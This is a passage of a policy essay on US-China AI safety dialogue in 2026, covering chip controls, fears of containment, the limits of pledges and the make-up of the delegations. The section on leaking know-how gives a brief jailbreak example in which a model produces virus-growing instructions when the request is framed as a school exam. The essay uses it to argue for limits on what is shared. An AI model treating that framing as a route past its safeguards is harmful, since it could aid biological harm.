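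Bessent's argument works even less well for civilian AI. If both countries promised to hold back powerful models for three months of testing, a company with an eight-month lead could keep the promise and stay ahead even if its rival cheated, but a company with a two-month lead would worry that its rival was cheating.

### Safety as a pretext

Chinese officials fear that Washington will use AI safety to hold their country back. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, the account linked to state television, gave that warning before the September talks. In July, Xi called for human control of AI while opposing "overstretching the national security concept". On 16 November, a reporter asked Mao Ning about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, and she objected to "closed and exclusive" circles in AI, according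 to China News Service.

The fear has some basis, because prominent Americans openly recommend combining safety talks with efforts to slow China down. McGuire proposes a narrow dialogue alongside a "maximum pressure" campaign of tighter chip controls. Anthropic has also argued for tighter controls, because it says companies and governments will neglect safety if Chinese models catch up. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and would benefit commercially from the policy, though that doesn't make its argument wrong. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA Group replied that publicly describing China's progress as a product of theft and loopholes would make technical talks on safety harder.

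A rule sincerely meant to improve safety can also hurt mainly one country. Suppose Washington proposed that no company may release a model for download if it can break into a bank's computer systems. The danger is real, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. But the leading American companies mostly keep their best models closed, so the burden would fall almost entirely on Chinese companies, and Beijing would call the rule containment.

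One test of a proposal is whether an American company with an equally dangerous product would have to obey it. Chip controls fail this test because they depend on where a company has its headquarters, regardless of how carefully it works. If a Hangzhou company rented 2,000 H100s in Malaysia to check whether its model could help someone make a pathogen, the data centre would need the same licence as one helping to train a targeting system. American officials could correctly reply that, for now, they can't tell from outside which job the chips are doing.

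Beijing can use the word "containment" too freely. Chinese companies' models do create risks for other people, and if the government dismissed every complaint about them as containment, it would have nothing to discuss in a safety dialogue.

### Does Beijing want safety or chips?

McGuire thinks China joins safety talks to get technology and has little interest in binding commitments. He says the Americans sent technical experts to Geneva to explain the greatest shared risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. He estimated that China was only eight months behind the United States, so he sees no reason for China to accept limits while it can hope to catch up.

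So far, China has won no visible relief from US chip controls through the AI talks. Washington approved H200 chip sales to China four months before Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue. American negotiators kept chip controls out of the New York session, and two months later the US government restricted the chip rentals.

There is better evidence that good relations in general have helped China. Nvidia had supplied chips to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American authorities suspect of diverting them to China. Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict those sales. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). But the Commerce and Justice departments said Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed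 since 2024. If Trump is right, Washington's wish to avoid a dispute helped China more than anything Chinese diplomats said about AI.

The charge that China is using the talks to stall is weaker. China can gain time from talks only if Americans hold something back during them, and nothing the two governments agreed in 2026 limits what American companies may build. The charge could become stronger if Congress delayed a chip bill to protect the next summit.

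Some people would deliberately trade chips for safety commitments. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, where McGuire also works, suggests relaxing the chip controls in return for a safety pact, since they didn't stop China from building powerful AI. Singer and Thorbecke both support dialogue but reject this bargain. One problem is that Beijing could break its promise the day after Nvidia delivered 100,000 chips, and Washington couldn't take them back. Renting out the chips would be fairer, because an American-supplied data centre could cut off a customer whose government had cheated. Washington could use the new licences for such an arrangement, though neither government appears to have proposed one.

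McGuire instead proposes widening the American lead to 18 or 24 months, so that a worried China negotiates seriously. He says nobody could verify an agreement today, but expects that China would later comply because superior American AI would detect cheating, which nobody has shown AI could do. He also says little about why a United States two years ahead would accept limits of its own. Trump, who told reporters in September, "Whoever wins with AI wins," already resists guardrails to protect a much smaller lead.

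### Do talks leak know-how?

Singer, who convenes unofficial meetings between American and Chinese experts, accepts that safety talks could give away dangerous know-how and proposes limits on what each side shares. He says the two sides could discuss how to organise a red team, a group that tries to make a model misbehave so that its developers can fix the problem, but shouldn't reveal the prompts they use to extract sensitive information or the specialised biological knowledge that went into a model. He also wants the US government to work closely with the leading AI companies so that officials don't give away secrets by accident.

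For example, an American tester could safely tell her Chinese counterparts that her laboratory gives two teams a week each and doesn't let them share notes. If she added that the model had produced instructions for growing a virus when the request was written as a school exam, she would have given them a working attack. But the second remark would be more useful to the people trying to fix the problem.

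These limits would probably keep the losses from formal meetings small. If the three agencies are right about distillation, Chinese companies have taken far more from American models through ordinary accounts than a delegation could learn at a meeting. China also seems to need less instruction than it once did. Singer notes that Shanghai AI Lab has tested models for extreme risks and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found its results similar to his company's. Urgent warnings about an incident are more likely to reveal something valuable, because there will be little time to edit them.

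### Pledges and false comfort

Andrew Harding of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, advises American officials to doubt that any guardrail they can't enforce or verify will constrain China. He would judge a summit by whether China keeps its earlier promises rather than by how many new ones the leaders announce. McGuire adds that China has a poor record on arms-control commitments and that its military strategists see such negotiations as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages.

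MacCarthy and Schonander give the best reply. They point out that neither country's policy of human control over nuclear weapons depended on the other's. The presidents negotiated only when and how to announce it. On this view, a pledge can't create false comfort if each side would have kept the policy anyway and gave up nothing in return.

That defence holds as long as nobody relies on the pledge. But an American captain near Taiwan might see an armed Chinese drone boat turn towards her ship. Remembering that Trump and Xi agreed on human involvement, she might assume that an officer is steering and wait for him to answer her radio call. If software is steering, she could lose the ship because she trusted a sentence from a television interview.

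The pledges do not appear to have made American leaders complacent so far. Washington tightened its chip rules the same week Bessent announced the military understanding, and he still describes Chinese models as dangerous. The risk would grow if officials began to cite a pledge as a reason to skip another precaution.

American sceptics disagree on a remedy. Harding distrusts promises without enforcement, but the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wants to avoid binding commitments. Its *AI Dialogue with China* supports continuous talks and voluntary norms because these don't oblige the United States to restrain itself while China doesn't. An incident channel would suit R Street, but Harding would presumably want to see China use it first.

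### Who has the technical authority?

The Chinese delegation in Geneva was poorly matched to the American one. McGuire and Singer agree on this, though one is sceptical of the dialogue and the other defends it. A diplomat led the Chinese delegation, but it also included people who weren't diplomats, contrary to what McGuire suggests.

In 2026 the same complaint applies to both countries. R Street argues that the Treasury is the right body for tariffs and currencies but has "no business establishing technical norms around AI safety". It worries that finance officials will produce formal commitments and measurements because these look good at a summit. China's negotiators are also trade officials, so the two delegations now match better, mainly because the American one has become less technical.

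The American critics could accept most of the following proposals for the dialogue. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* suggests a working group that starts with information that can be shared with little risk before moving on to harder technical and political questions, with help from companies and scientists. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua wants each government to name the departments responsible and hold regular discussions between officials and technical experts. His colleague Xiao Qian considers a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and prefers narrow subjects such as safety evaluation, according to *China, US launch AI dialogue*.

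China has more specialists to send to talks than it did in 2024. The number of Chinese papers published each month on the safety of advanced AI rose about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to figures Thorbecke cites from Concordia AI, a research group that follows AI safety in China. But only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any release in the past year.

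The objection therefore still applies to the delegations, but no longer to the country as a whole. Either government could address it quickly by sending people who test models to the next session.

### Washington's changes of mind

Chinese officials can fairly ask how long an American commitment will last. In January 2025, Biden's administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Trump's administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally rescind most of it until November 2026. Morrison Foerster notes that for those 18 months, companies weren't sure which parts still applied.

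Policy also changes within a single presidency. Trump approved H200 sales to China in January 2026 and restricted rentals of American chips ten months later. In between, his Treasury and Commerce secretaries disagreed publicly about how to treat Nvidia. A Chinese negotiator who reached an understanding with one of them could not be sure the other would respect it.

This unreliability probably affects what China is willing to buy. Bessent complained in November of a "paucity" of Chinese orders for the H200 and attributed it to China's effort to build its own chip industry. Harding cites a July report that a sale of Boeing aircraft was in trouble because Beijing feared depending on American support that Washington could later restrict. If China hesitates to rely on the United States for aircraft parts, it is very unlikely to base its military planning on an American promise about software.

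The best reply is that American policy has been steadier than it looks. Morrison Foerster describes a clear long-term trend, with interruptions, toward more chip controls since October 2022. The policy of human control over nuclear weapons also stayed in place after Biden left office. But Beijing hopes for a different kind of continuity than steadily tightening controls, and the nuclear policy lasted because it suited Washington. China's commitment has been no more reliable, since it broke off military talks in 2022 without a change of leader.

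A government is most likely to keep a commitment when it has its own reasons to. Sheehan argues that each country getting better at making AI safe matters far more than the two agreeing to do the same things on safety. American policy will probably change again after the next presidential election, but Shanghai AI Lab can keep testing its models for extreme risks whoever wins.
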